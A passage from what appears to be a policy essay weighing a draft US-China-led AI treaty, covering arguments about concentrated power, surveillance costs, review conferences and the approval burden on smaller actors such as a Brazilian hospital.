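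Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They would limit abuse by defining the powers narrowly, sharing control between countries and making the system more transparent. Lehane makes a milder version of this argument, saying that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, since the leading companies now largely write their own rules.

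The reply is strong if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, or if the self-improvement loop stalls, people would live under the surveillance without having avoided any danger. The treaty has no end date, and its review conferences, held every three years, could end it only if both the United States and China agreed.

The draft also concentrates power in the United States and China, which could amend the treaty by themselves and bind every other member to the changes. Unless the technical body had granted an exemption, a hospital in Brazil that wanted to train a medical model with 10²³ operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, either of whom could refuse. The council is small so that it can act quickly, and it starts with these two countries because they lead in AI. It could admit more members only if both agreed.
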